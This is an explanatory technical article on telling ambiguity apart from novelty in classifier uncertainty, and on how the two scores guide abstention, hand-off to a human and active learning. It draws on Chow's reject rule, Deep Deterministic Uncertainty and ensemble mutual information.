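# Using separate ambiguity and novelty scores to decide when an AI system asks for labels, abstains or hands over to a human

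## Two reasons for doubt and the actions each one calls for

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers train it on many examples that people have labelled, and it usually returns a probability for each category. When the highest probability is low, practitioners commonly take it as a sign of doubt. The input may support more than one answer, or the training data may have contained too few similar examples. Engineers have worked since the 1950s on what a recognition system should do when it is in doubt, and much of the later work tries to tell these two causes apart, because a remedy for one can be useless against the other.

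### One classifier and three images

A classifier that reads handwritten digits might receive a clear 7, a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, or a picture of a shoe. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) compared these three kinds of input on a large scale. They trained image networks on their Dirty-MNIST dataset, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with digits that have several plausible labels, and then gave the networks pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

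The scrawl is a case of ambiguity, which is doubt that remains however much training data there is, because the input itself supports more than one label. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The shoe is a case of novelty, which means how unlike the training data an input is. Novelty is a common proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which is harder to measure. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt due to what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

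Mukhoti and colleagues checked that the two quantities respond differently to data by training the same kind of network on increasingly large shares of Dirty-MNIST. As the share grew, feature density (how common an input's internal representation is among those of the training data) rose, while softmax entropy (the spread of the output probabilities) stayed roughly the same. This is the expected result if feature density tracks doubt that more data can remove and softmax entropy tracks doubt that it can't.

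Ambiguity at an input x depends on the probability of each label y given x, which is p(x, y) divided by p(x). If the process that produces digits never produces shoes, then p(x) is zero for the shoe and the ratio is undefined. The network still returns ten probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that their spread is arbitrary for such inputs. Networks trained on the same data can give the same clothing picture low, high or intermediate entropy. An ambiguity score is therefore informative only for inputs that are reasonably familiar.

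### Removable error and strangeness

For decisions it helps to state both kinds of doubt as expected error. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, do so for a router, a system that passes some queries from a cheap model to a costly oracle, such as a larger model or a human expert. Write f\*(x) for the true distribution of labels at input x, f(x) for the model's predicted distribution, and L(f\*, f) for the expected loss of predicting f when labels follow f\*. Then

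L(f\*, f) = L(f\*, f\*) + [L(f\*, f) − L(f\*, f\*)].

The first term on the right is the irreducible loss, the expected error of the best possible predictor on this input. The bracket is the reducible loss, or regret, which is the model's expected error minus the irreducible loss. It is never negative if the loss is "proper", meaning that no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution.

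Suppose half of all careful readers call the scrawl a 4 and half call it a 9. Loss in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the label that turns up. The best predictor gives each label 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit, which is irreducible. An overconfident model that gives 0.9 to the 4 and 0.1 to the 9 has an average loss of about 1.74 bits. Better training could remove the extra 0.74 bits, so a model can still have something to learn about an ambiguous input.

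Reducible loss also differs from novelty, although system builders often use one as a substitute for the other. A model can be badly wrong on familiar inputs. If its designers allow only straight boundaries between classes and the true boundary curves, the model will keep making errors in regions full of training examples. Reducing those errors requires a richer family of models rather than more examples of the same sort. A model can also be wrong with high confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test images from the ImageNet photograph collection that a network trained for that collection misread as a typewriter keyboard and a stone wall, with probabilities of about 83% and 88%.

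A classifier can also be right about an unfamiliar input. For example, one whose training examples of 7 had no bar may still recognise a 7 with a bar through its stem. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, reports a medical case in which Van der Plas and colleagues trained a sleep-stage classifier on adults only. It was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% of the time on children. An outlier detector that withheld the predictions for most of the children reduced the risk of error. But if the withheld predictions were typical of the children's, the detector discarded about two correct answers for every mistake it caught. The classifier also erred on more than a fifth of the adult cases, even though it was trained on adults.

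The scores that engineers use for novelty differ from novelty itself in another way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that a distance computed on a classifier's internal features measures whether those features are atypical, not whether the input came from another source. Training shapes the features to separate the known classes, so the features of a classifier trained on digits may lack the information needed to tell a shoe from a digit.

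Ambiguity is also "irreducible" only relative to the information the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when each example has one measured feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, more images of isolated digits would not help tell the 4 from the 9, but a postal clerk who holds the whole envelope can often do so from the name of the town.

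### What a system can do besides answer

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, organise their survey by what a system does about its doubt: it may abstain, defer to another model, defer to a human expert or inform the user. Peale and colleagues mention asking the user for clarification as a fallback. Adding requests for training labels gives six actions:

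- Predict: return the most probable label.
- Query a label: ask a person for a label that will join the training data. The benefit comes later, on other inputs.
- Hand off: pass the present decision to a human or a stronger model. The benefit comes now, on this input.
- Abstain: give no answer.
- Hedge: return an answer that names several possible labels or states their probabilities.
- Ask the user to clarify: seek more information about the input itself, for instance a second photograph.

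The label query and the hand-off are easy to confuse because both may show the same image to the same person. If the system stores the expert's answer for retraining, one answer serves both purposes. But an image can need one without the other. For example, a shoe that turns up once in a million envelopes needs a decision today but is hardly worth adding to the training set.

Whether a single confidence number is enough depends on how many of these actions the system can take. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of doubt may be irrelevant to an agent that must make a prediction, and Bayesians often use this argument to defend keeping all uncertainty in one probability distribution. One number also suffices when the only alternative to predicting is to abstain at a fixed penalty, because only the total expected loss matters. In that setting, the router of Peale and colleagues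 reduces to a confidence rule.

Suppose the classifier gives the scrawl a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9. It also gives a barred 7 a probability of 0.5 for 7 and 0.5 for 2, although every human reader calls it a 7. Both images have the same confidence and the same expected loss of 1 bit. An oracle that knows the true label distribution would lose nothing on the barred 7 but would still lose 1 bit on the scrawl. The gain from a hand-off is exactly the reducible loss, minus the fee for consulting the oracle. If that fee is equivalent to 0.2 bits, handing over the barred 7 saves 0.8 bits, while handing over the scrawl wastes 0.2. A rule that uses only the confidence cannot tell the two cases apart. Peale and colleagues conclude that routers based on confidence alone often send the oracle inputs on which it would do poorly too.

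Their argument assumes an oracle that has the same input as the model. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that human experts can use features the model never receives, such as additional medical test results. Such experts can resolve some of the uncertainty that is irreducible from the model's input alone, so handing over an ambiguous input may still help.

### From one reject rule to two

Rejection, the older name for withholding a decision, was the first of these actions to be treated mathematically. C. K. Chow did this in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. He treated rejection as one more possible decision alongside the c characters and assigned a loss to every outcome, because some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The best system computes the expected loss of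 each of the c + 1 decisions and chooses the one with the lowest. Chow described the component added for rejection as a channel that examines how ambiguous the signal is. Ashok Agrawala reprinted the 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

The 1970 paper gives the rule in the form that later authors cite. If all errors cost the same amount W_e, all rejections W_r and all correct readings W_c, the system should reject whenever the highest label probability falls below 1 − t, where

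t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

With penalties of 10 for an error, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, t is 0.1 and the machine rejects any character whose most likely reading has a probability below 0.9. Chow also showed that t is the rate at which further rejections reduce errors. At t = 0.1, ten further rejections prevent about one error, and the other nine would have been correct readings. Rejected characters went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". A rescan obtains a better input, while manual inspection hands the character over to a human. These remedies address different problems, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

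Chow's rule can also miss inputs that don't belong to any known label, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier. The probability of label i given x is p_i F(x | i) / f(x), where p_i is how often the label occurs, F(x | i) is how common x is among examples of that label, and f(x), the mixture density, is how common x is overall. Dividing by f(x) makes the probabilities sum to one but removes the information about how rare the input is. If ten digits are equally frequent and a shoe has density 10⁻⁹ under "7" and 10⁻¹² under each of the rest, the formula gives "7" a probability of 0.99, so Chow's rule accepts that label.

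Dubuisson and Masson proposed a fix in 1993. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, they were the first to put a threshold on the mixture density itself, so that the system rejects any input for which f(x) is too low. They called this distance rejection and contrasted it with Chow's ambiguity rejection. Using both tests gives a rule with separate thresholds for the novelty and ambiguity scores, each tied to a different action.

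Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) later applied ambiguity and distance rejection to cars in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal emission limit. Their system rejected a reading for ambiguity when neither class reached a probability of 0.7, and for distance when the density fell below 0.02. Distance rejection alone was too coarse. It classed both a half-aged converter, which is still legal, and a ruined one as unknown, so they marked out separate regions of the feature space for "unknown good" and "worst". They noted that distance-rejected readings could also be grouped and learnt as new classes, which amounts to a label query.

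Le Capitaine and Frélicot trace hedged output to Ha, who extended Chow's rule so that a system could return a subset of the labels, such as "4 or 9", where Chow's rule would have rejected the input outright. Conformal prediction behaves similarly, returning every label it cannot exclude at a chosen error rate. For two-class problems, *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) interprets an empty set as a rejection for novelty and a set with both labels as a rejection for ambiguity. This interpretation is a little fragile because one setting governs both outcomes. As the permitted error rate rises, the same input can go from two labels to one and then to none, even though it is no more novel than before.

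Where Dubuisson and Masson wrote of distance rejection, Hendrickx and colleagues speak of "novelty rejection", and they keep the older term "ambiguity rejection". They define both through a standard breakdown of expected squared error at an input:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the spread of the true answers, bias is the systematic gap between the average trained model and the truth, and variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set. Novelty rejection is used when variance is high, and ambiguity rejection when noise or bias is high. This sense of ambiguity is broader than the one defined above because it includes errors that a better model would remove, such as those from fitting a straight boundary to a curved one. Ruggieri and Pugnana put those errors in a third category and respond to them by switching to another model. Readers who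 move between the two surveys need to check which sense of ambiguity is meant.

Noise and variance can both be large at one input, as with a smudged numeral in an unfamiliar script. The breakdown therefore doesn't require the two scenarios to be mutually exclusive, although Hendrickx and colleagues describe them that way. Each score can be low or high, which gives four cases. The shoe can fall in either cell of the bottom row, depending on the entropy a particular network assigns it.

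| | Low ambiguity score | High ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|
| Low novelty score | Predict | Hedge, ask the user to clarify, abstain, or hand off to someone with extra information |
| High novelty score | Hand off, query a label | Hand off, query a label, or abstain |

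## Computing the two scores from one trained classifier

Sorting inputs into those four cases requires two scores for each input. Mukhoti and colleagues compute both from a single network using a method called Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. "Deterministic" means each input passes once through one fixed network, whereas most earlier methods averaged several networks or several randomised passes. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in getting a network with suitable internal features.

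### From an image to two scores

A neural classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called its features, and a final softmax layer, which turns z into a probability for each class.

1. Train the network on the labelled data in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label).
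2. Run the training set through the finished network once and record each image's features from the last convolutional layer. For each class y, compute the mean of its feature vectors, their covariance matrix (how widely they spread in each direction) and the class's share of the training set, q(y). The mean and covariance define a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, density q(z | y).
3. For a new input, compute the features z and their density, q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y). The novelty score is −log q(z), so rare features score high.
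4. For the same input, take the softmax probabilities p_y and compute their entropy, −Σ_y p_y ln p_y. This is the ambiguity score. It is zero when one class has all the probability and ln 2, about 0.69, when two classes have half each. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats equal one bit.

Statisticians call the second step Gaussian discriminant analysis. It needs no further training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Lee and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a network's features, but used one covariance matrix for all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues report in the 2023 version of their paper that using a separate matrix for each class detected unfamiliar images better in every comparison except those with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

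The softmax probabilities usually need a correction before the fourth step, because modern networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling divides the final layer's raw outputs by a constant T, which the engineer chooses on held-out labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy. If the raw outputs for two classes are 4 and 0, T = 1 gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.09 nats, while T = 2 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and an entropy of 0.37 nats. Temperature scaling doesn't change the features, so the novelty score stays the same.

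The system checks the novelty score first, because the entropy is informative only for familiar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues set the default cut-off at the density that 99% of the training images exceed, which doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

A cut-off of this kind has to be relative to the training set because the raw values mean little. The average log density of the Dirty-MNIST test images was about −1,279 when the network had trained on 10% of the data and about −270 trillion when it had trained on 1%. The second figure is probably so low because 1% of the data leaves only about 120 images per class, too few to estimate how 512 features vary together. The covariance matrix then has no inverse until the engineer adds a small constant to its diagonal, and the density falls extremely fast in directions that the training images didn't cover.

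### Four points in a two-dimensional feature space

Suppose the features have only two dimensions. Two equally common classes, A and B, form round clouds with unit covariance around (−2, 0) and (2, 0). If d_A and d_B are the distances from z to the two centres, the density is

q(z) = ½ · (1/2π) · exp(−d_A²/2) + ½ · (1/2π) · exp(−d_B²/2).

At (0, 0) both distances are 2, so the log density is −ln(2π) − 2, or about −3.8. The same two Gaussians give the class probabilities. The log odds of B against A are 4z₁, where z₁ is the first coordinate, so the entropy depends only on a point's horizontal position.

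| Features z | Log density | Entropy (nats) | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −2.5 | 0 | A typical B |
| (0, 0) | −3.8 | 0.69 | Familiar, halfway between A and B |
| (0, 6) | −21.8 | 0.69 | Unfamiliar, equally far from A and B |
| (10, 0) | −34.5 | 0 | Unfamiliar, far out on B's side |

Entropy alone doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 6), although the density at (0, 6) is about 66 million times lower. It also doesn't distinguish the typical B at (2, 0) from the point at (10, 0). A rule based only on entropy would accept (10, 0) as a clear B, much as Chow's rule accepts the shoe as a 7.

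Density alone fails differently, because it can't distinguish clear inputs from ambiguous ones. The point (2, 1.6) has the same log density as the ambiguous point (0, 0), −3.8, but it is clearly a B and its entropy is close to zero. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the densities of clear and ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST overlap in the same way. Using both scores separates the four points. A log-density cut-off that 99% of the training data exceed would lie near −7. It would keep (2, 0) and (0, 0) and flag the other two, and entropy would then distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 0).

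### Features that keep unfamiliar inputs apart

The density can be low for a shoe only if the network places the shoe's features away from those of the digits. If the network gives a shoe and a digit the same features, a failure known as feature collapse, no calculation on those features can tell them apart.

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore want the distance between two inputs' features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves. To achieve this, they use residual connections and spectral normalisation. A layer with a residual connection adds its input x to what it computes, g(x), so that differences between inputs carry through to its output, x + g(x). *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines spectral normalisation as rescaling each layer's weight matrix during training by its largest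 singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

If spectral normalisation keeps g from stretching distances by more than a factor c, then the residual block x + g(x) changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. The lower limit prevents collapse only when c is below 1. For Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues set the normalisation coefficient to 3 by cross-validation. The inequality guarantees no lower limit at that value, so the case for their features is mainly experimental.

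They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance is 50%. Three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST and then had to recognise Fashion-MNIST clothing as unfamiliar:

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
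| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

LeNet and VGG-16 have no residual connections, and on LeNet the density did worse than the entropy it was supposed to improve on. The ResNet-18 result is impressive, but clothing looks very different from digits, and the gains are smaller on harder comparisons.

One such comparison used a larger residual network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, trained on the 100 object categories of CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of object photographs. Without spectral normalisation, the density reached 78.1% and softmax entropy 81.5%. With it, the density reached 83.1%, but entropy also rose, to 82.6%. On CIFAR-10 the density did better than entropy even without normalisation, which led Mukhoti and colleagues to suspect that the density's performance depends mostly on the residual connections. An engineer who fits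 Gaussians to an existing network should therefore compare the result with plain entropy.

### Why the Gaussians do not replace the softmax layer

In the two-class example the Gaussians supplied the class probabilities as well as the density, which suggests dropping the softmax layer and reading both scores from one model. Proposition 5.3 of the paper explains why this generally costs accuracy in one score or the other. The joint probability of a label and a feature vector splits into two parts:

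log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z).

Maximising the first part gives the best class probabilities, and maximising the second gives the best density, but fitting one Gaussian per class maximises their sum. At that maximum the slopes of the two parts cancel, so unless both are zero, a small change to the Gaussians that improves one part makes the other worse. This conflict usually arises because the Gaussians must overlap to express ambiguity, and widening them to overlap makes them fit the data less closely. The two-class example avoids the conflict only because its features follow the two Gaussians exactly, which real features rarely do.

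Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated the conflict with three synthetic classes and 4% wrong labels. Optimising the Gaussians for class probabilities gave an average loss of 0.179 on the labels and a loss of 5.30 on the density. Fitting one Gaussian per class gave 0.217 and 4.76. This second fit modelled the density better but was overconfident. Its predicted class probabilities had almost no entropy at a point that the wrong labels had made ambiguous.

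On CIFAR-10, class probabilities from the Gaussians were almost as accurate as those from the softmax layer of the same Wide-ResNet (95.88% against 95.97%), but they were less well calibrated. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.12%, compared with 2.23% for the softmax layer. This difference matters a good deal for an ambiguity score, which depends on the probabilities themselves, but hardly at all when only the label is needed.

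The Gaussians aren't the best possible density either, since a mixture that could ignore the labels reached a slightly lower loss of 4.71 in the synthetic test. Mukhoti and colleagues accept the difference because fitting by class needs only one pass through the data.

### Measuring disagreement in an ensemble

The main alternative is an ensemble, a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same task. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard way to split its uncertainty. Let p₁, …, p_M be the class probabilities from M networks, p̄ their average and H the entropy. Then

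H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)] + (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

The left side is the predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. The last term is the mean entropy of the members and is used as the ambiguity score. The bracket is the mutual information, which is the average amount one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member made the prediction. It measures how much the members disagree and is used as the score for epistemic uncertainty.

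With two members and two classes the arithmetic is short (all values in nats):

| Members' probabilities | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so predictive entropy is the same whether the members agree on 50/50 or contradict one another, but the two terms on the right differ between these cases.

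In the two-class example, networks disagree when their training runs produce different boundaries. Suppose one run produces log odds of 4z₁ + z₂ and another 4z₁ − z₂, where z₂ is the second coordinate, so that their boundaries lean in opposite directions. At (0, 0), both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, and the mutual information is zero. At (0, 6), the log odds are 6 and −6, so the networks assign about 99.8% probability to opposite classes, and the mutual information is 0.676 out of a maximum of 0.693. The ensemble therefore separates the ambiguous point (0, 0) from the unfamiliar point (0, 6), which entropy did not.

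It does not catch (10, 0), where both networks have log odds of 40 in favour of B, because their agreement there can't be distinguished from agreement near the data. Mukhoti and colleagues found something similar on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. The predictive entropy of a three-network ensemble was high only along the boundary between the crescents, while the feature density was high only on the crescents. They attributed the ensemble's failure to the simplicity of the data, which leads all its members to generalise in the same way.

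### What disagreement implies for a single network

The decomposition also leads to Proposition 5.2, an argument against using one network's entropy as a novelty score. Suppose the predictive entropies of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, differ by at most ε under an ensemble, and the mutual information is higher at x₁ by more than δ. Mutual information and mean entropy add up to the predictive entropy, so the mean entropy must be lower at x₁ by more than δ − ε. If δ is at least ε, the mean is lower at x₁, so at least one network must assign lower entropy to x₁, the less familiar input.

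The contradicting pair in the table is the extreme case, because either member alone gives the unfamiliar input an entropy of zero and a true 50/50 input 0.69. A single classifier is one draw from the possible members, and its builder can't know in advance which kind it will be. So the better an ensemble's disagreement indicates novelty, the less reason there is to trust any one network's entropy to indicate it.

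The proposition shows that the order can reverse, but not how often it does. If the unfamiliar input also has a much higher predictive entropy, ε exceeds δ and the proposition doesn't support any conclusion. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore trained 30 copies of Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ran them on the house numbers in SVHN. The distribution of entropies varied considerably from copy to copy.

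Over 25 runs, softmax entropy still detected the house numbers with an average AUROC of 94.4%, against 97.9% for feature density, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for its average result on that pair of datasets. Because CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, high entropy there seldom indicates ambiguity and can serve as a sign of novelty. Entropy did much worse on Dirty-MNIST, where half the familiar images come from the ambiguous set.

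### Choosing between density and an ensemble

Density takes much less computation than an ensemble. In a test that labelled every pixel of a photograph, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 264 milliseconds per pass for their density method and 876 for a three-network ensemble, which also takes three times as much training. The two methods detected novel inputs about equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-O, a set of pictures outside ImageNet's categories, the density of a ResNet-50 scored 71.3%, against 62.4% for the mutual information of three such networks. With VGG-16, which lacks residual connections, the ensemble did better, scoring 60.6% against 54.3% for density. An ensemble is therefore the safer choice when a network lacks residual connections and nobody can retrain it with a different design.

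Ensembles also perform well in newer tests. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared several uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Ensembles clearly outperformed an ordinary single network at recognising photographs from two quite different collections as unfamiliar.

Mutual information also has limits as a measure of what a model has yet to learn. The networks in a standard ensemble train on the same data, so they differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates this training randomness from the variation that a fresh sample of data would cause, which a standard ensemble does not capture.

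Mutual information can't detect an error that every network makes. If all the networks draw the same wrong boundary, the mutual information is zero however large the reducible loss. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They generated their own targets for 13 real tabular datasets so that they could calculate the true expected excess loss, and compared 17 methods against it. Most of the methods tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the excess loss, because they missed the predictor's own bias. These were regression tasks, but the reasoning also applies to classifiers.

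Small ensembles also restrict which pairs of scores can occur. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that if both members of a two-member ensemble are completely certain, the mutual information is either 0, when they agree, or ln 2, when they disagree. More generally, mean entropy and mutual information constrain each other whenever the mean entropy is below about ln 2 divided by the number of members. They proved where the boundary lies for two classes, and their simulations support it for more than two.

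If four of five ensemble members are certain that a digit is a 7 and the fifth gives 7 a probability of 0.9, the mean entropy is 0.065 nats and the mutual information is 0.033. When members are this confident, the mutual information must be the smaller score, whatever the reason for the doubt. Larger networks make more predictions of this kind. When Christensen and colleagues increased network size from 4 million to 41 million parameters, mutual information fell to about 20% of the total, even though the larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Adding members shrinks the region where the two scores constrain each other, which extends to a mean entropy of 0.14 nats with five members and 0.07 with ten.

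## Choosing which inputs to send for labelling

The two scores are useful before a classifier goes into service, when its builders decide which inputs are worth paying people to label. Choosing these label queries by how much they are likely to improve the model is called active learning. The engineer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and then repeats four steps:

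1. Train the model on the labelled set.
2. Score every input in the pool with an acquisition rule, such as "highest softmax entropy" or "lowest feature density".
3. Send the inputs with the highest scores to a human labeller.
4. Add the new labels to the labelled set and go back to the first step.

The loop ends when the model is accurate enough or the budget runs out. A selection rule is useful only if it reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection, which takes almost no computation. Several of the rules below don't meet this standard.

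### How much one label can teach

Suppose a model gives an image equal probabilities of being a 4 and a 9. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats whatever its cause, but the value of a label depends on how much the training data already show about p, the share of careful readers who would call the image a 4. The table gives that value as the mutual information between the label and p, in nats.

| What the data leave open about p | Total uncertainty | Information in a first label | Information in a second label |
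|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: p is 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| p is either 0 or 1, with equal chances | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| p may be anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The scrawl from the first section belongs in the top row once the training set holds enough images like it. Another label, whether 4 or 9, would leave the correct prediction at 50/50. The barred 7 belongs in the middle row because all readers agree about it and one label is enough to resolve the uncertainty. The bottom row describes an unfamiliar image that may or may not be ambiguous. A label on such an image has some value, but each further label is worth less. After ten labels that split evenly, the next one provides about 0.04 nats of information, while the total uncertainty is still 0.69 nats.

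A rule based on total uncertainty treats all these cases alike, so it can keep requesting labels for scrawls indefinitely. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed ranking inputs by mutual information instead, a method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Disagreement within an ensemble is a practical estimate of this mutual information.

### The 2021 experiments with digits

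The case for feature density as an acquisition rule began with experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues. They started with 20 randomly chosen digits from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. In each round they labelled the five highest-scoring images, stopping at 300 labels. All the networks in the first comparison were ResNet-18s, including the three in the ensemble.

| Acquisition rule | Labels needed for 90% accuracy on clean MNIST |
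|---|---|
| Mutual information, ensemble | 155 |
| Feature density, one network | 160 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble | 185 |
| Softmax entropy, one network | 245 |

Density needed about a third fewer labels than softmax entropy. It also performed nearly as well as the ensemble's mutual information, with only one network to train per round instead of three. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the labelled set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 in steps of 500, density again clearly beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

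These results are weak evidence about ambiguity, however, because clean MNIST contains few ambiguous digits for a rule to avoid. A more likely reason for the difference is that one network's entropy is an unreliable measure of what it has yet to learn, especially after training on a few dozen images. The ensemble figures fit this explanation. Using three networks instead of one, while still ranking by entropy, reduced the number of labels needed by 60, and ranking by mutual information reduced it by another 30.

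The second pool, used to test ambiguity, had 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing inputs by density gave 70% accuracy at 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never gave much more than 50%. The ensemble's mutual information also did well, but its predictive entropy fell further behind density as the labelled set grew.

Three other methods did much worse than density on this pool. They were SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16, a network without residual connections. SNGP adds a distance-sensitive final layer but still outputs a single entropy. DUQ scores an image by its distance from the nearest class centre. An ambiguous digit lies between two centres, so DUQ can score it much like an image that is far from all of them.

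A pool in which 60 of every 61 images are ambiguous is an extreme case. Random selection would find only three or four clean digits in 220 queries. The experiment shows how badly entropy can fail, but it doesn't measure how often entropy would fail this way on an ordinary pool.

### Why density did not keep choosing ambiguous digits

The second experiment is puzzling because all 20 starting images were clean, so the training set had no ambiguous digits either. Those digits should have received high novelty scores and used up the labelling budget, much as they did when images were chosen by entropy. The learning curves plot accuracy against the number of labels, so they don't show how many of the chosen images were ambiguous. The paper gives parts of an explanation but doesn't test it directly.

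Mukhoti and colleagues note that an input stops being novel once it joins the training set. After the system receives labels for a few blends of 4 and 9, the region around them is no longer sparse, and similar blends lose their high novelty scores. Their entropy stays high however many of them are labelled. A system that selects inputs by density could therefore waste some early queries on ambiguous digits before moving on to other inputs.

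Consistent with this, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) found in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* that ambiguous digits tended to have higher feature density than clean ones in a network trained on both. However, this describes the end of the labelling process, not the first few rounds.

Mukhoti and colleagues also report that density-based novelty and ensemble disagreement both fell as the training set grew, with a correlation of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST. Recomputing the correlation from their averages shows that it is based on only three training-set sizes, so it is consistent with the explanation but adds almost no support for it.

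The way they made the ambiguous digits may matter more. To remove what they call "junk", they discarded candidate images on which an ensemble's predictions disagreed, then sampled the rest to cover a range of entropies. The remaining images were therefore ones that existing MNIST networks consistently predicted to be ambiguous. This pool favours mutual information and probably density too, since such images can't be very unfamiliar to a network trained on ordinary digits. But a network trained on only 20 images hasn't yet learned to recognise ordinary digits, so the filter can't fully explain the results in the early rounds.

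In those rounds, some clean digits may have been more novel than the ambiguous ones. A random set of 20 images has about a 12% chance of missing any given digit, so on average it lacks slightly more than one of the ten classes. A clean example of a missing class could lie further from the labelled images than a blend of two classes that are present.

The density estimate is also very crude at this stage. With about two images per class, the score depends almost entirely on the small constant that the engineer adds to each covariance matrix. It then ranks images roughly by their distance from the few labelled ones, which favours variety. Anyone repeating the experiment could settle much of this by recording the share of ambiguous images in each batch.

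### Later tests that favour separation

Steger and colleagues repeated the task with the same 1:60 ratio, 20 starting images and five queries per round. To get ensemble-like disagreement with less computation, they attached ten linear output layers, each making its own prediction, to one shared feature extractor. In one version, an extra term in the training loss pushed these layers to disagree on altered images, such as digits whose patches had been shuffled. Over five runs, choosing images by mutual information worked better in both versions than using the softmax entropy of a single network, and about as well as using density or a full ensemble. This supports the earlier result, but the test used the same artificial digits, which had been through the same filter.

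In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided having to estimate the scores. They trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that computes the exact probability density of any image, on each class of real photographs, then used the flows to generate new images. Because each flow gives p(x | y), the density of image x given class y, Bayes' rule gives the true label distribution for every generated image. The reducible loss of any classifier on that image can then be calculated exactly.

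An experiment on generated 64-by-64-pixel versions of ImageNet photographs compared selecting inputs at random, by highest predictive entropy and by highest true reducible loss. Selecting by reducible loss needed 47.8% fewer queries than entropy to reach the same accuracy in the middle of the learning curve. With equal budgets, its gain in accuracy was 1.6 times as large.

No real project knows the true label distribution, so these figures are an upper limit on what better uncertainty estimates could achieve. They also don't isolate the benefit of avoiding ambiguous images. The best possible predictor erred on only about 4% of these images, so serious ambiguity was fairly rare. Unlike entropy, true reducible loss also finds confident mistakes. If a classifier gives 99% probability to the wrong one of two labels, its entropy is only 0.06 nats but its reducible loss is 4.6. Some of the 47.8%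 presumably came from such images, which neither density nor disagreement can reliably find.

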